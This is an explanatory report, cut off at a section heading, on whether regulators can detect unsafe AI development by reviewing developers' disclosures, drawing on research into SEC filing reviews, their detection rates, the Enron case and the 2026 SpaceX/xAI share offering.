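# Can regulators detect unsafe AI development by reviewing developers' own disclosures?

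## What does a regulator do when it reviews a company's disclosures?

In a disclosure review, a regulator reads documents that a company wrote about itself, then sends the company written questions. Officials do not visit the company or search its records. The longest-studied example is disclosure review at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the sale and trading of shares. SEC staff read the reports that companies file and write to a company when something looks wrong, missing or unclear. The agency has published these letters since 2005, so researchers have had two decades to study what the reviews catch and miss.

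Officials who deal with AI have begun to do similar work. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish safety policies, test results and incident reports. Under new laws in California and the European Union, public officials receive at least some of this material. They don't yet have much experience reviewing it. The SEC has reviewed disclosures for far longer, but its staff do so on behalf of investors, whose questions about an AI company can differ considerably from the public's.

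### What the official gets to see

A regulator can also learn about a company through audits, inspections and investigations, which all reveal more than reading its disclosures does. If a manufacturer reports $100 million of unsold goods, a disclosure reviewer sees only that figure and the text around it. The reviewer can compare the figure with last year's, with competitors' filings and with the news, and can write to ask how the company arrived at it, but cannot look in the warehouse.

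In an audit, an independent accounting firm tests the figure. Its staff count a sample of the goods, trace ledger entries back to invoices, and write to banks and customers to confirm the company's claims. The company chooses and pays the firm, which raises persistent concerns about auditors' independence. The auditors give an opinion on whether the financial statements contain a material misstatement, an error large enough to sway someone who relies on them. That opinion does not cover the rest of an annual report, such as the pages on business risks.

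In an on-site inspection, public officials go to the premises and choose what to look at. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at American power reactors. Bank examiners read loan files and question the people who approved the loans. The SEC's inspectors examine brokers, investment advisers and other financial firms. They don't normally inspect ordinary companies that sell shares to the public.

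An enforcement investigation begins with a suspicion that someone broke the law. Once authorized by the SEC, enforcement staff can subpoena emails and bank records and question witnesses under oath, so they could find out who at the manufacturer knew that the warehouse was half empty. Disclosure reviewers have no subpoena power, and one who suspects fraud can do little more than refer the matter to the enforcement staff.

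SEC reviewers have an advantage because the annual financial statements they read have already been audited. An AI developer's account of its own safety tests is not audited unless a law requires it or the developer arranges it, so an official reviewing it starts with less reason to trust the numbers.

### The SEC's filing review, step by step

The SEC's Division of Corporation Finance reviews companies' disclosures. It assigns companies by industry to several offices of lawyers and accountants. The SEC's *Filing Review Process* (2019) describes how these reviews work.

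It starts with selection. Staff pick some filings by criteria that the agency keeps secret, presumably so that companies cannot write around them. They also work to a legal minimum. In section 408 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, lawmakers required the SEC to review every reporting company (one that must file regular public reports) at least once in three years. The same section lists what should move a company up the queue:

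- a material restatement, meaning a formal correction of financial results it had already published;
- a share price that swings much more than others';
- a very large market value;
- for an emerging company, a share price out of line with its earnings;
- operations that significantly affect an important sector of the economy.

The SEC may add any other factor it considers relevant. The statute requires each review to cover the company's financial statements but otherwise leaves the depth to the SEC, which describes its duty as "some level of review" every three years.

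Staff then decide how much of the filing to review. In a full review, they read all of it. In a financial statement review, they read the accounts and the accompanying text, mainly the section in which managers explain the year's results. In a targeted review, they read only one or a few specific items. A company that has had its three-yearly review may therefore have had only part of its filing read.

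When SEC staff think a company could comply better, they send a comment letter, which is a numbered list of questions and requests. A comment might ask why a company records revenue when it ships a product and not when the customer accepts it. Staff can ask the company to correct the filing, add to it, or write the next one differently. They can also ask for supplemental information, which lets them look slightly beyond the filing, but that information still comes from the company. Many reviews end without comments, leaving no letter for the SEC to publish, so outsiders cannot tell how closely staff read those filings.

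The company answers each comment, usually within about ten business days, though an SEC guide for small businesses mentions extensions. The exchange is fairly informal. Each letter lists the names and phone numbers of the staff involved, and a company that disagrees can ask them to reconsider or raise the matter with the division's director. The SEC says a company's explanation alone often settles a comment. If it does not, the company amends the filing or staff send more questions.

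The SEC closes the review when no comments remain open. A company that already has shares on the market gets a letter saying the review is complete. A company that wants to sell new shares can ask the SEC to declare its registration statement "effective", which permits the sale. The SEC posts its letters and the company's replies on EDGAR, its public database of filings, no sooner than 20 business days after the review closes. Companies can ask the SEC to withhold sensitive passages.

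SEC staff have far more leverage over a company waiting to sell shares than over one that has filed an annual report. By law, a registration statement takes effect 20 days after filing, even if staff have not finished reviewing it. Companies routinely give up this right by including a clause on the cover that postpones the date until the SEC acts, so they cannot sell until staff are satisfied. An annual report is already public when staff review it, so they must rely on the company's wish to avoid trouble and on a rule that larger companies disclose any material staff comment left unresolved for about six months.

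The SEC says its staff do not judge the merits of a transaction or whether an investment suits anyone. It also says that a review "is not a guarantee that the disclosure is complete and accurate", because that responsibility stays with the company and those who helped it write the filing. It is a federal crime to tell investors that the SEC has approved a share offering or vouched for the accuracy of a prospectus. A company could describe a reckless plan fully and honestly and pass review. This is a drawback for anyone who hopes to use the same method to find unsafe AI development, since the reviewer checks whether readers have been told about the danger, and the company remains free to go ahead with the plan.

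### The review of SpaceX

One recent SEC staff review covered an AI developer's business. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, acquired xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, on February 2, 2026. xAI already owned the social network X. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Four months later, SpaceX raised $75 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public.

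Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026), who write newsletters on accounting and corporate disclosure, reconstructed the review from the published letters in *Post-mortem*. SpaceX confidentially submitted its first draft on March 30, and SEC staff sent their first letter 25 days later, on April 24. SpaceX's *Confidential Draft Submission No. 2 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated May 7, less than two weeks after the letter. SpaceX filed the public version on May 20, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on June 1, and a further amendment on June 3. The shares began trading on June 12, and the SEC released the correspondence on July 13, close to the earliest date its policy allows.

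The first letter to SpaceX, an unusually complicated company, contained 56 comments. Usvyatsky and McKenna cite a sample of 50 recent IPOs that the accounting firm Deloitte examined, in which the first letter averaged 22 comments and the longest had 45. Other large companies have received about as many as SpaceX, or more: the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase received 55 before its 2021 listing, the caterer Aramark 84 in 2013, and the Chinese online retailer Alibaba 86 in 2014. The rest of the SpaceX review was ordinary and took roughly the usual time. There were four rounds of comments, where three to five is typical, and 74 days passed between the first draft and the first trade.

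What did they ask about? In May, before anyone outside could read the letters, Usvyatsky and McKenna had compared the confidential draft with the public version and guessed which changes the SEC had prompted. The National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO About to Launch Into Orbit* (2026), an abridged version of that analysis, lists the main changes:

- **User metrics.** SpaceX changed how it dealt with monthly active users, a common measure of a social network's size. Staff had repeatedly asked why the company did not present this and similar figures.
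- **Risk factors.** These are the warnings that a prospectus must contain about what could go wrong.
- **Shareholder rights.** The public version said more about clauses that send disputes to arbitration, fix which courts can hear them, and restrict shareholders' ability to sue.
- **Asset lives.** SpaceX revised what it wrote about the useful lives of some AI-related assets. A company spreads the cost of equipment over the years it expects to use it, so a longer assumed life means a smaller expense, and a higher profit, each year.
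- **Tax accounting.**

When the letters came out, the two writers found SEC comments that matched the changes in all five areas. They were checking their own predictions, but anyone can now look up the letters. They also found comments that had led to no change in the prospectus, which fits the SEC's remark that an explanation is often enough. An investor comparing only the two versions could not have known that staff had raised those points, and nobody buying on June 12 had the letters. Since 2012, companies have been able to submit drafts confidentially so that a firm that abandons its offering does not reveal sensitive information needlessly. The correspondence stays private along with the drafts.

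Usvyatsky and McKenna's summary mentions two AI topics that staff raised, both commercial: whether SpaceX should report its AI business in more detail, and how much it had voluntarily disclosed about an agreement with Anthropic, another AI developer. The summary does not establish that staff asked about AI safety. Staff may have asked how xAI tests its models somewhere in the 56 comments or the later rounds, but if so, Usvyatsky and McKenna, who specialize in disclosure, did not include the question among the points they found most noteworthy.

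SpaceX's disclosures did mention AI harms. Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now* reports that the company warned investors that Grok's "Spicy" mode, which lets users make sexual images and videos, and its "Unhinged" voice mode could cause regulatory and reputational trouble for SpaceX. The earlier draft had mentioned an Irish data protection inquiry, and The Jerusalem Post said it was unclear whether regulators might shut all of SpaceX out of some markets or only xAI. Such a passage treats harm to the people in the images as a possible cause of penalties for the company. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) points out that risk factors also protect the company from later lawsuits, because investors cannot easily complain about a danger they had read about.

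Outside groups thought SpaceX's prospectus left things out. SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, wrote to the SEC on June 16, four days after trading began. Bloomberg Government reported the group's complaint that SpaceX had not disclosed that most of xAI's co-founders left between February and late March, or mentioned a March post in which Musk wrote that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC argued that these events might have called for an impairment test, a check on whether an asset is still worth what the accounts show. SpaceX had written only in general terms about "changes in personnel" and other efforts to integrate its AI business.

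SOC is not a neutral party, since it owned no SpaceX shares and had already warned investors against buying them. The departure of founders also does not by itself prove that a company's assets have lost value. Still, the departures and Musk's post were public, so an SEC reviewer could have found them with a search engine and asked about the omission. If xAI's staff had run a safety test that went badly and kept the result to themselves, neither SOC nor the SEC would have had anything to check the prospectus against.

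### Harm to people who own no shares

Like SOC, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union whose members' pension funds hold roughly $3 trillion, complained about what investors might lose. In a letter of May 6, AFT (2026) asked the SEC to examine SpaceX's risk factors, accounting and governance closely, but did not raise the safety of the company's AI models. Anyone who wants the SEC to act on a filing has good reason to argue this way, because Section 408 directs the agency to review companies "for the protection of investors".

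The legal test for what a company must disclose also focuses on shareholders. Under the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Harm to other people can pass that test, but generally because it costs the company money. Suppose an AI model caused serious injuries and the developer expected to pay $100 million in fines and settlements. For SpaceX, that would be about half of one percent of the $18.5 billion in yearly revenue that AFT cites. SEC staff warn companies against treating every small sum as immaterial, particularly where it hides something unlawful. Even so, a reviewer with dozens of other questions to ask might reasonably not ask about the $100 million.

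The gap between investors' interests and the public's is wider for the worst harms. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. An accident that did ten times as much damage as the company is worth would cost them the same as one that just bankrupted it, so a well-informed investor has no financial reason to distinguish between the two, although the public does.

A review on investors' behalf should still pick up many dangers to the public, because investors care about lawsuits, bans and lost customers, and an AI developer that hurts people risks all three. The warnings about Grok are an example. Such a review is more likely to pick up a danger when victims know who harmed them and can sue, or when a regulator is already investigating, as in Ireland. It is less likely to pick up a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, which is the kind that tests of a new model's capabilities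 are supposed to reveal.

The SEC's legal mandate extends slightly beyond investors. Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Letter to SEC re SpaceX IPO* (2026) quotes the standard that the agency applies to an offering as "the public interest and the protection of investors". But in a 1976 case about the Federal Power Commission, the Supreme Court held that the words "public interest" in a regulatory law take their meaning from the law's purposes and do not license an agency to promote the general welfare. An SEC examiner who asked xAI whether Grok could help someone make a weapon would need to explain how the question related to the share price. The examiner, a lawyer or an accountant, would probably also need help judging the answer.

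Congress can change this by requiring safety disclosures by law. In 2010, a few months after an explosion killed 29 men at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, it ordered mining companies to list safety violations and deaths at their US mines in the reports they file with the SEC. Reviewers can now look for that item in a mining company's annual report, but the form on which SpaceX registered its shares has no such item for AI models. The mining figures also rely on government inspections, which AI developers mostly don't face. Inspectors from the Mine Safety and Health Administration go underground and write up violations, and the company adds up the totals for its report.

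## How much misreporting does disclosure review catch?

When SEC staff question a company about its accounts, they catch about a third of the errors that later come to light. The true share is lower because some errors never come to light. Both conclusions come mainly from Matthew Kubic, an accounting researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, who devised a way to measure the reviewers' performance in hindsight. Kubic wrote in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Effective Is the SEC in Identifying Financial Reporting Errors?* that the SEC's own performance reports covered how much staff reviewed and how quickly they responded, but not how many errors they found.

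### Counting catches and misses

Kubic used restatements to identify which filings contained an error. Each comment letter identifies the periods whose accounts the SEC is reviewing. If the company later restated those accounts, they must have contained an error when SEC staff read them. Kubic then had to work out whether the staff or someone else had found it.

Hills, Kubic and Mayew (2020), in *SEC Disclosure Regulation of State Sponsors of Terrorism and Financial Reporting Oversight*, credit the SEC with a catch if the company restates during the review or within 135 days, and the restatement concerns a topic that staff raised in their letters. For example, if staff asked about revenue and the company restated its revenue a month later, that counts as a catch. It counts as a miss if the company restated its taxes instead, or waited two years to restate its revenue. They also compared letters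 and restatements by hand and got closely matching results.

The rule can still overcount or undercount the errors that SEC review catches. It would overcount if a company's auditor had independently found the revenue error in the same month, and undercount if the company argued for longer than 135 days before accepting that the SEC staff were right.

*Examining the Examiners* (Kubic, 2021) covers SEC reviews in which staff sent a comment letter. In 4.6% of these reviews, staff found an error that led to a restatement. Companies eventually restated 13.6% of the periods under review. Dividing 4.6% by 13.6% gives a detection rate of 34%, so for every error staff caught, they missed about two that came out later. Auditors had probably removed most of the easy errors from the annual accounts before the SEC saw them, so the 34% rate can't be applied directly to AI developers' unaudited safety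 reports.

Kubic's 2017 working paper, which he summarized on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gave a higher detection rate of 47.6%. Of 17,624 reviews between 2005 and 2014, he counted 1,114 (6.3%) in which staff caught an error and 1,228 (7.0%) in which they missed one. The combined 13.3% is almost the same as in the published version, so Kubic seems to have reclassified many errors from caught to missed. A stricter test of what counts as a catch probably explains most of the change.

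Timing may have contributed as well. In the working paper, the detection rate stayed below 45% for several years, then jumped above 60% in 2014, the last year Kubic covered. Companies had had the least time to discover what the SEC missed in that year's filings, so some of the misses were probably still undiscovered.

The 34% figure is the one to use because Kubic published it after revising the work. If anything, it is too high. Hills and colleagues applied the same rule to 17,818 reviews of annual and quarterly reports, up to 2016, and found that staff caught 26.8% of the known errors.

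### Errors that nobody finds

Kubic could count a missed error only if someone later found it and the company restated. Otherwise, he counted the report as error-free. His data therefore includes every error that reviewers caught but leaves out some that they missed, which overstates the detection rate.

A little algebra shows how much this could matter. Take 100 reviews in which staff sent a letter. They caught 4.6 errors, and other people later found 9.0 more (13.6 minus 4.6). Now suppose that only a share *q* of the errors staff missed ever came to light. Staff must then have missed 9.0/*q* errors altogether, and the true detection rate is

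4.6 / (4.6 + 9.0/*q*)

| Share of missed errors that surface (*q*, illustrative) | Reviewed periods that contained an error | True detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6% | 34% |
| 1/2 | 22.6% | 20% |
| 1/3 | 31.6% | 15% |

Nobody has measured *q* for SEC reviews, and these values only illustrate the range, but there is good evidence that it is below 1. *Revealing Corporate Financial Misreporting* (Curtis, Donelson and Hopkins, 2019) studied companies that had backdated stock options, pretending to have granted them to executives on an earlier day, when the share price was lower. This hid part of the cost of paying the executives. The paper used public information to estimate the effect on earnings and identify companies that had, with 95% probability, materially misstated them. Only 11.5% of these companies restated their earnings, even after heavy press coverage had warned boards of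 directors to look for the problem.

Backdating was an unusual case, and *q* can't be as low as 11.5% in general. That would imply that about five in six of the periods in Kubic's data contained an error, which is hard to believe. But if most companies failed to correct an error that newspapers were writing about, they are unlikely to have corrected all the obscure ones.

Kubic's sample also leaves out reviews that ended without a comment letter. Staff caught nothing in those reviews, so they missed any errors that were there, and including those reviews would lower the detection rate further. However, staff often let a company fix a problem in its next filing without restating, and the detection rate is lower because Kubic doesn't count these catches. These tend to be smaller problems, because a company has to correct a material error formally. For errors serious enough to require a restatement,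 34% is therefore best treated as an upper bound.

An AI regulator couldn't currently do even this calculation for its own reviews. Companies restate their accounts under established rules, and a commercial database collects the announcements. AI developers' safety reports have no comparable record of corrections, so the regulator couldn't count the cases of misreporting that its reviews missed.

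### Fraud

A restatement doesn't show why the accounts were wrong. A clerk may have misread a rule about leases, or the chief executive may have invented sales. The cause matters because the reviewer's main tool is a written question. A pointed question will often lead an honest company to check, find the mistake and admit it, but a dishonest company can lie in its reply too.

In the working paper, Kubic found that staff were more likely to catch errors connected with fraud, as well as severe and pervasive errors, which he took as a sign that the SEC directs its limited staff to the worst cases. Hills and colleagues likewise found a detection rate of 36.9% for severe errors, ten percentage points above the rate for all errors. But these comparisons include only errors that eventually surfaced, so staff may be good at spotting clumsy fraud while skillful fraud never enters the data.

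The SEC's role looks much smaller in research that starts from known frauds. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came out between 1996 and 2004. They attributed about 7% of detections to the SEC, 10% to auditors and 17% to employees. Journalists and industry-specific regulators also each detected more than the SEC. The 7% includes detections by the SEC's investigators, so the staff who review filings accounted for at most 7% and probably less. However, the figures mostly predate the 2002 law that made the SEC review every company regularly.

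*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. About a fifth of large public companies used Andersen in 2001, and after the scandal they all had to find new auditors. The new auditors had good reason to be suspicious, and journalists and investors searched these companies for similar fraud.

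Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's former clients with the clients of other auditors, counting only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001. For example, if investigators exposed fraud at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies, and the two groups had been equally honest beforehand, then at least 2% of the other companies must have committed fraud without being caught. That would mean people detect at most a third of frauds in normal times. The best estimate from the real data is almost the same, at 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. From this, the researchers calculated that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

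The estimate depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. Dyck and colleagues cite earlier research that found Andersen's audits were similar in quality to other auditors', and they also made their own comparison of the two groups of clients. If Andersen's clients were more dishonest, the share of fraud that stays hidden would be smaller than estimated. But the extra scrutiny after Enron can't have exposed everything, which would make the share larger. Dyck and colleagues also acknowledge that they use the word "fraud" loosely, since their cases ended in settlements and no court ruled on whether anyone meant to deceive.

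The estimate for restatements alone was 0.34. That is close to the lowest value of *q* in the table but measures something slightly different, the share of all misstatements that anyone, including the SEC, finds. If a third of all misstatements surface and SEC staff catch 34% of those, they catch about 11% of the total. This combination is rough because the two studies cover different years and companies, but it suggests that the 15% in the table isn't unduly pessimistic.

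### What the SEC read at Enron

When Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001, it was the largest company in American history to have done so. Congress wanted to know why the SEC had noticed nothing. *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002), by staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, reviews the agency's dealings with the company.

In the decade before Enron's collapse, SEC staff reviewed four of its annual reports, for 1991, 1995, 1996 and 1997. They read the last three only because Enron or its affiliates had a merger or share offering pending. They made two comments on the 1995 report, both about details of a pension plan, and finished the 1996 report in three days without comment. They made 15 comments on the 1997 report, about matters such as how Enron described the risks of its trading business and where it recorded the cost of looking for oil and gas. The Senate staff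 thought that, even with hindsight, these comments had little to do with the fraud.

Nobody at the SEC reviewed Enron's annual reports for 1998, 1999 or 2000. Beller (2002), a memo to the SEC's general counsel from the director of the division that reviews filings, explains why. The division aimed to review each company's accounts every three years. It had reviewed Enron's accounts up to September 30, 1998, so the next review wasn't due until the autumn of 2001. When Enron filed documents for new share sales in the meantime, staff briefly screened each one to decide whether it needed a review, and let everything through except one legal opinion. The division also had software that flagged companies resembling ones that had gone bankrupt, or doing suspiciously better than their competitors. In August 2001, after critical press reports, staff marked Enron's next annual report for a full review,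 but Enron never filed that report, which was due in April 2002.

The Senate staff concluded that reviewers who read the later reports would at least have had a chance of exposing the fraud, because the documents contained warning signs. Enron was among the fastest-growing companies in the country and had turned from an energy company into a trading company. Its report for 2000 listed more than 50 pages of affiliates, many of which it kept off its balance sheet. A note to the accounts disclosed deals with partnerships run by a senior Enron officer (Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer). As early as 1998, at least one large institutional investor kept Enron out of its actively managed portfolio because it found the filings too complicated.

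A reviewer who saw all this could have questioned Enron, but would have had to rely on Enron's own answers. SEC staff described a review to the Senate investigators as a "desk audit". They looked at whether a company had explained its accounting policies, but generally not at whether it had followed them. The Senate staff wrote that if a company lied about how much revenue it had received, a routine review might well not detect it and "is not designed to".

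The 1997 report is a good test because SEC staff did review it. In November 2001 Enron restated its results for the previous four and a half years, including all of 1997. By Kubic's rule this would be a miss. A special committee of Enron's board traced part of the error to Chewco, a partnership that Enron had left out of its accounts. Accounting rules allowed this only if outsiders had put enough of their own money into the partnership, and a side agreement meant that they hadn't. Reviewers could not have learned about the side agreement by reading the 1997 report. Enron had at least mentioned the later partnerships, so a persistent reviewer might have learned more about those or passed the case to the enforcement staff.

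The SEC routinely skipped companies like Enron. In the 2001 fiscal year, staff reviewed the financial statements in about 16% of annual reports, and more than half of public companies had gone three years without such a review, according to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs. Staff can't catch misreporting in filings they don't review, so a detection rate for reviewed filings overstates the rate for all filings. The SEC must now review each company at least once every three years, and it has nearly 300 people to cover more than 7,400 companies, according to Ho's *SEC IG Urges Better Guidance, Documentation for Selecting Company Filings for Review*, which reports on an August 2025 audit by the agency's inspector general. The auditors checked 43 recent reviews and found that staff had recorded what they planned to cover in only about 40% of them.

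### Reviewers, workload and distractions

The detection rate depends a good deal on who reads the disclosures. In Kubic's working paper, SEC staff caught more errors when the review team had more people or better-paid people. They also caught more when they asked additional accounting questions and when they refused to accept a weak answer. In the data that Hills and colleagues used, each extra team member raised the chance of catching an error by about half a percentage point. Staff caught an error in only 3.2% of those reviews, so this is a relative increase of about one-seventh.

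Reviewers' expertise matters as well as their number. Hills and colleagues found that teams with more accountants caught more errors, and teams with more lawyers caught fewer. Do and Zhang, in *Styles of Regulators*, followed 358 SEC staff members and found that companies were less likely to restate their accounts later if their reviewer was a certified public accountant. They also found that some reviewers are much tougher than others. A reviewer a quarter of the way down the range raised 44% more topics than one three-quarters of the way down, and took 61% longer to finish. The SEC doesn't seem to match tough reviewers with difficult companies, so how thoroughly a company is reviewed depends partly on luck.

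Kubic found no link between examiners' salaries over time and the errors they caught, and he estimated the financial reward for catching an error at less than $1,000.

Kubic also found that staff missed more errors when deals such as IPOs and mergers increased unexpectedly. The SEC has to deal with those filings promptly, so annual reports get less attention. Ege, Glenn and Robinson (2020), in *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality*, found that the SEC's letters were also of lower quality during such surges. By contrast, Gunny and Hermis (2019), in *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities*, studied the yearly rush that occurs because over 70% of companies close their books in December. Staff sent fewer letters during the rush but concentrated on the worst cases, and there was no sign that they missed more of the serious problems. The results may be compatible,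 because the SEC can plan for a yearly rush but not for an unexpected wave of mergers.

Review budgets are partly political. Blackburne (2014), in *Regulatory Oversight and Financial Reporting Incentives*, obtained the budgets of the SEC's industry review offices. Offices had less money when the companies they oversaw donated to more of the members of Congress who supervise the SEC. For each additional candidate that the average company in an industry supported, the budget for reviewing that industry was $56,000 to $208,000 lower. Blackburne doubted that the companies were deliberately buying weaker reviews and thought the lower budgets might be a side effect of lobbying on other issues.

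A reviewer's former employer can affect a review even when nobody is trying to influence it. Most SEC accountants used to work for one of the four big audit firms, and many end up reviewing companies that their old firm audits. In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva matched the work histories of more than 250 SEC accountants to over 19,000 reviews. Among reviews of accounts known to contain an error, teams that included a former employee of the company's audit firm caught the error 16% to 19% of the time, compared with 32% for other teams, according to the McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*. An earlier version of the study found a smaller relative difference, about 30%.

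The connected reviewers asked fewer questions about the parts of the accounts that later proved wrong. When they did ask the right question, the company was less likely to restate its accounts as a result. Toynbee suspects that they did this unconsciously. They had no money at stake, and they were reviewing their old firm's clients rather than the firm itself. The SEC seems to keep new accountants away from those clients for a year, but the effect was strongest during their first three to five years. An AI regulator will have a similar problem if it hires its experts from the few companies that train the most capable models. The problem might be worse, because those experts would be reviewing their former employers directly.

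SEC staff can also miss accounting errors when they ask companies about unrelated matters. The share of their letters asking about business in countries that the State Department had designated as sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran and Sudan, rose from about 2% in 2005 to 12% by 2018. One letter asked the toymaker Mattel about a news report that shops in Iran were selling Barbie dolls. Hills and colleagues found that when a letter contained such a question, staff were 44% to 65% less likely to catch an accounting error and asked fewer questions about the accounts.

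Companies with business all over the world probably have complicated accounts, in which errors are harder to find, but the effect remained when the researchers compared otherwise similar companies in several ways. They calculated that an unmeasured factor would have to be at least 3.5 times as important as everything they measured to explain the effect away. Questions about other business risks had no such effect, so adding just any topic doesn't seem to cause the problem. The cause may be adding a topic that the reviewers aren't trained for, and the SEC was replacing accountants with lawyers over the same period.

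This has some bearing on proposals to have the SEC ask about AI safety, which its accountants know as little about as they do about terrorism. Hiring a few specialists might not be enough to keep the new questions from weakening the rest of the review. The SEC had a separate office to support reviewers with the terrorism questions, and the reviewers still caught fewer errors in their other work.

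### Is a third too low?

Kubic does not call the SEC's detection rate bad, pointing out that nobody knows what the best rate would be. Catching every error would take far more staff, and companies would spend much more time answering letters. The SEC also has other duties, so reviews that miss two out of three errors might be a sensible use of its budget. *The road not taken*, a study of SEC enforcement cases, offers some support for this view. Its results are consistent with an agency that gets the best detection rate it can from limited resources, while private lawsuits deal with some of the misconduct it does not pursue.

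The argument is reasonable for accounting errors, most of which do limited damage before someone corrects them. How far it applies to other subjects depends on how much harm a missed problem does. A detection rate of a third would be much harder to defend if the document under review were the only warning that a dangerous AI model was about to be deployed.

A more serious objection to using the detection rate as a measure of success is that it leaves out deterrence. A company that expects the SEC to read its accounts may prepare them more carefully or decide against committing fraud, and the detection rate doesn't count the errors this prevents. In principle, an agency could have a low detection rate because it had already deterred all the errors that are easy to catch.

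Blackburne's budget figures provide some evidence that review deters misreporting. When a review office had more money relative to the amount of material it had to read, the companies it oversaw were less likely to issue accounts that they later restated, and less likely to make fraudulent disclosures. Restatements should have risen if the extra money had only helped staff find existing errors, so the fall suggests that companies were making fewer errors to begin with. Blackburne thinks deterrence could explain why the SEC uncovers so few of the frauds that eventually come out.

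## Does being reviewed change what companies do?

Suppose SEC staff write to a company that pays little tax because it books much of its profit in a foreign subsidiary. The company could change the wording of its next annual report to describe the arrangement more fully. It could make its reporting more accurate by correcting its tax figure, if it had miscalculated it. Or it could change its conduct and stop sending profits abroad. It can make any of these changes without the others, so it could describe the practice clearly and still continue it.

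A clearer description of a dangerous practice doesn't by itself make anyone safer. Anyone who hopes that disclosure review will make AI development safer therefore has to separate changes in what companies' documents say, how accurate they are, and how companies behave. People who write about SEC reviews often count all three as improvements. In 2022, Cunningham and Leidner surveyed 80 papers on SEC filing reviews. Researchers mostly agree that SEC comment letters change documents, but they disagree more about whether the letters improve accuracy or change conduct.

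### Revised documents

SEC staff don't close a review until the company has dealt with their comments, so its documents are likely to change. Johnston and Petacchi (2017), in *Regulatory Oversight of Financial Reporting*, found that companies amended a filing straight away in over 17% of cases. More often, a company promises to write its next report differently. Corrections to published results are much rarer. Dechow, Lawrence and Ryans (2014), in *SEC Comment Letters and Insider Sales*, found them in less than half a percent of exchanges about annual reports. Kubic, counting more broadly, found them in 4.6%. By either count, the SEC mostly obtains new or clearer text.

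*The Switch Up* (Cunningham, Johnson and colleagues, 2015) summarizes a study by Bozanic, Dietrich and Johnson of how companies changed their wording after an SEC review. The study concluded that most changes were of the kind the SEC wants. The revisions were associated with a smaller gap between what managers and investors knew and with a lower risk of lawsuits, which gives companies a selfish reason to cooperate.

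A letter to one company can also change what its competitors write. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, measured how much companies that had received no letter rewrote their risk factors from one year to the next. These companies rewrote more if the SEC had commented on the risk factors of the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. After a letter to the industry leader, they also wrote more about their own circumstances, which Brown and colleagues measured as the text left after removing wording shared with the industry or with companies in general. The companies therefore weren't just copying the leader's boilerplate, and they were then less likely to receive a comment on their own risk factors.

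Part of this effect may have another cause. A new danger, such as a wave of cyberattacks on retailers, could prompt the SEC to question the largest retailer, but the others might have rewritten their warnings anyway. Still, companies do try to learn what the SEC is asking. Dechow and colleagues note that the big accounting firms publish yearly summaries of the SEC's main comments, often by industry, to help clients avoid a letter.

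*SEC Oversight on Climate-Related Disclosures*, by Cong, Li and colleagues, covers a subject closer to AI safety, because climate change mostly harms people who own no shares in the company. In 2021 and 2022, SEC staff questioned companies about how they described climate change in their filings. The companies then wrote more about climate risks in their annual reports, and those reports became more consistent with their separate sustainability reports. They also hired more people with environmental skills. Cong and colleagues interpret the hiring as a way to meet the SEC's disclosure requirements, which a company can do without reducing its emissions.

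### Why reviewed companies are hard to compare

It is harder to show that an SEC letter made a company's accounts more accurate or changed its behavior. SEC staff review some companies more closely than others, and they write only when something in a filing concerns them. Companies that receive letters therefore already differed from the others before the letter arrived.

An unusual figure can also return to normal without a review. For example, a company that normally pays 28% of its profit in tax might pay 20% one year because of a one-off credit. A reviewer notices the low figure and sends the company a letter, and the next year the company pays 28% again. Anyone who compared the two years would attribute the increase of eight percentage points to the letter, even though it would have happened anyway.

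Researchers can't fully adjust for how the SEC chooses which filings to review, because the criteria are secret and the SEC's own records are limited. The SEC's inspector general recommended in an August 2025 audit that staff document how they select annual reports for elective reviews (those beyond the legal minimum) and how they decide how much to cover (SEC OIG, 2025).

Researchers often match each company that got a letter with a similar company that didn't, and compare how the two changed. This removes trends that affect everyone, but the SEC may have read the second company's filing too and found nothing to ask about, which would mean the two already differed before the letter was sent. Some researchers instead compare companies that all received letters, but on different topics.

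A better method is to find something that changed the amount or type of oversight for reasons unrelated to the individual company. Blackburne's comparison of SEC office budgets does this, although industries that donate more to politicians may also differ in other ways. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used the introduction of government oversight of audit firms. When this oversight reached a company depended on the company's financial year-end, its auditor and the inspection timetable, which had little to do with how honest its accounts were.

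A regulator could get even better evidence of whether review changes what companies do by randomly choosing which of their models or reports to read closely. Randomly choosing which companies to review would reveal little because there are so few frontier AI developers.

### What happened when the SEC published its letters

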